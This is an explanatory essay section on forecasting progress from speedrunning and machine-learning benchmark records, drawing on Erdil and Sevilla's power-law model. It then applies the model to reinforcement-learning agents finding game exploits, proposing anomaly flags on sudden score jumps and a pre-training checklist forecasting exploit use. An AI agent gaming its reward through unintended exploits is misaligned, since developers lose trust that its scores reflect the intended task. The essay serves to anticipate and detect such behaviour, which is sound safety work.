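### What speedrunning records can forecast

Speedrunning leaderboards record small improvements as well as famous discoveries, so they are less selective than a list of great glitches. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 records in 25 speedrunning categories and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks to see whether the same kind of model could forecast both.

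In their model, if Rₜ is the time of the t-th record in a category, the typical size of the next improvement is

log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = A × t^β.

For an average speedrunning category, A is about 0.083 and β is about −0.93, so the first improvement typically cuts the record time by 8 percent, the tenth by 1 percent and the fiftieth by 0.2 percent. With a second model for the timing of new records, forecasts made eight weeks ahead were off by 3.17 percent, compared with 3.99 percent for a forecast of no change.

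On the machine-learning benchmarks, improvements shrank more slowly than in speedruns, with a β of about −0.57. The tenth was typically 27 percent as large as the first (measured in log-odds), compared with 12 percent for speedruns. Erdil and Sevilla took this to mean that the benchmarks were far from their limits, but the data ended in November 2021, so they cover an earlier generation of benchmarks. A version of the model predicted the size of the next improvement better than a forecast of no change, with an error of 16.9 percent instead of 24.0 percent.

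The model predicts that about one improvement in 50 will be more than seven times the typical size. It doesn't predict what will cause these large improvements, and a record can improve a lot without anyone discovering a new trick.

The history of A02 in Trackmania shows the difference between discovering a technique and executing it well. Discovering that speedsliding helped before the jump took 0.04 seconds off the record, and better landings later took off another 0.13. William B discovered a shortcut over the wall, but his first run with it was slower than the existing record, so a list of records would leave that run out.

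Erdil and Sevilla also noticed that progress suddenly switched from slow to fast in a few of the 25 speedrun categories. A major new glitch could cause such a break, but so could an influx of better players, and the paper doesn't identify the causes. There were too few breaks to study, and no category clearly had more than one, so their model leaves them out.

The records are evidence against a simple theory of progress, in which players keep making attempts of the same average quality until somebody gets lucky. Under that theory, a record better than 90 percent of attempts would take about ten attempts to beat, and one better than 95 percent would take about 20, so the waits between records would grow exponentially. The actual waits stayed roughly constant or grew slowly, so players must have been getting better, making more attempts or both.

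A developer could use this kind of model during training to flag when an agent's best score suddenly improves by much more than the trend predicts, then watch what the agent is doing. This would miss exploits with small benefits, such as the seam on A01, which saved less than a tenth of a second.

### A forecast to make before training

Before training an agent, a developer can list the exploits that players have found in the game, including the ones they ban, and check three things about each:

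1. Can a short script perform the exploit with the agent's controls and at its decision rate?
2. Does the script earn more reward than ordinary play, over the period that the agent takes into account?
3. Does the untrained agent sometimes stumble on a rough version that already pays?

If all three answers are yes, a reasonable forecast is an 80 percent chance that the trained agent will use the exploit regularly. If a rough version reduces reward, the chance is about 20 percent, unless the agent learns from players who use the trick or gets a temporary bonus for it. If the script can't perform the exploit or earns nothing extra from it, the chance is perhaps 5 percent. These figures are rough judgements from the cases, not measured rates.

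Skiing should pass all three checks in the original Tribes. Suppose a developer trains an agent from scratch to capture flags on hilly maps. The agent can press jump on any frame, has no recordings of human play and gets no reward for speed itself. The developer runs the training five times, each long enough for the agent to capture flags reliably.

The forecast is that the agent will ski down most long slopes in about four of the five runs. If each run independently had an 80 percent chance of success, fewer than three would succeed only about 6 percent of the time, so a result that low would be good evidence that the forecast was too confident.
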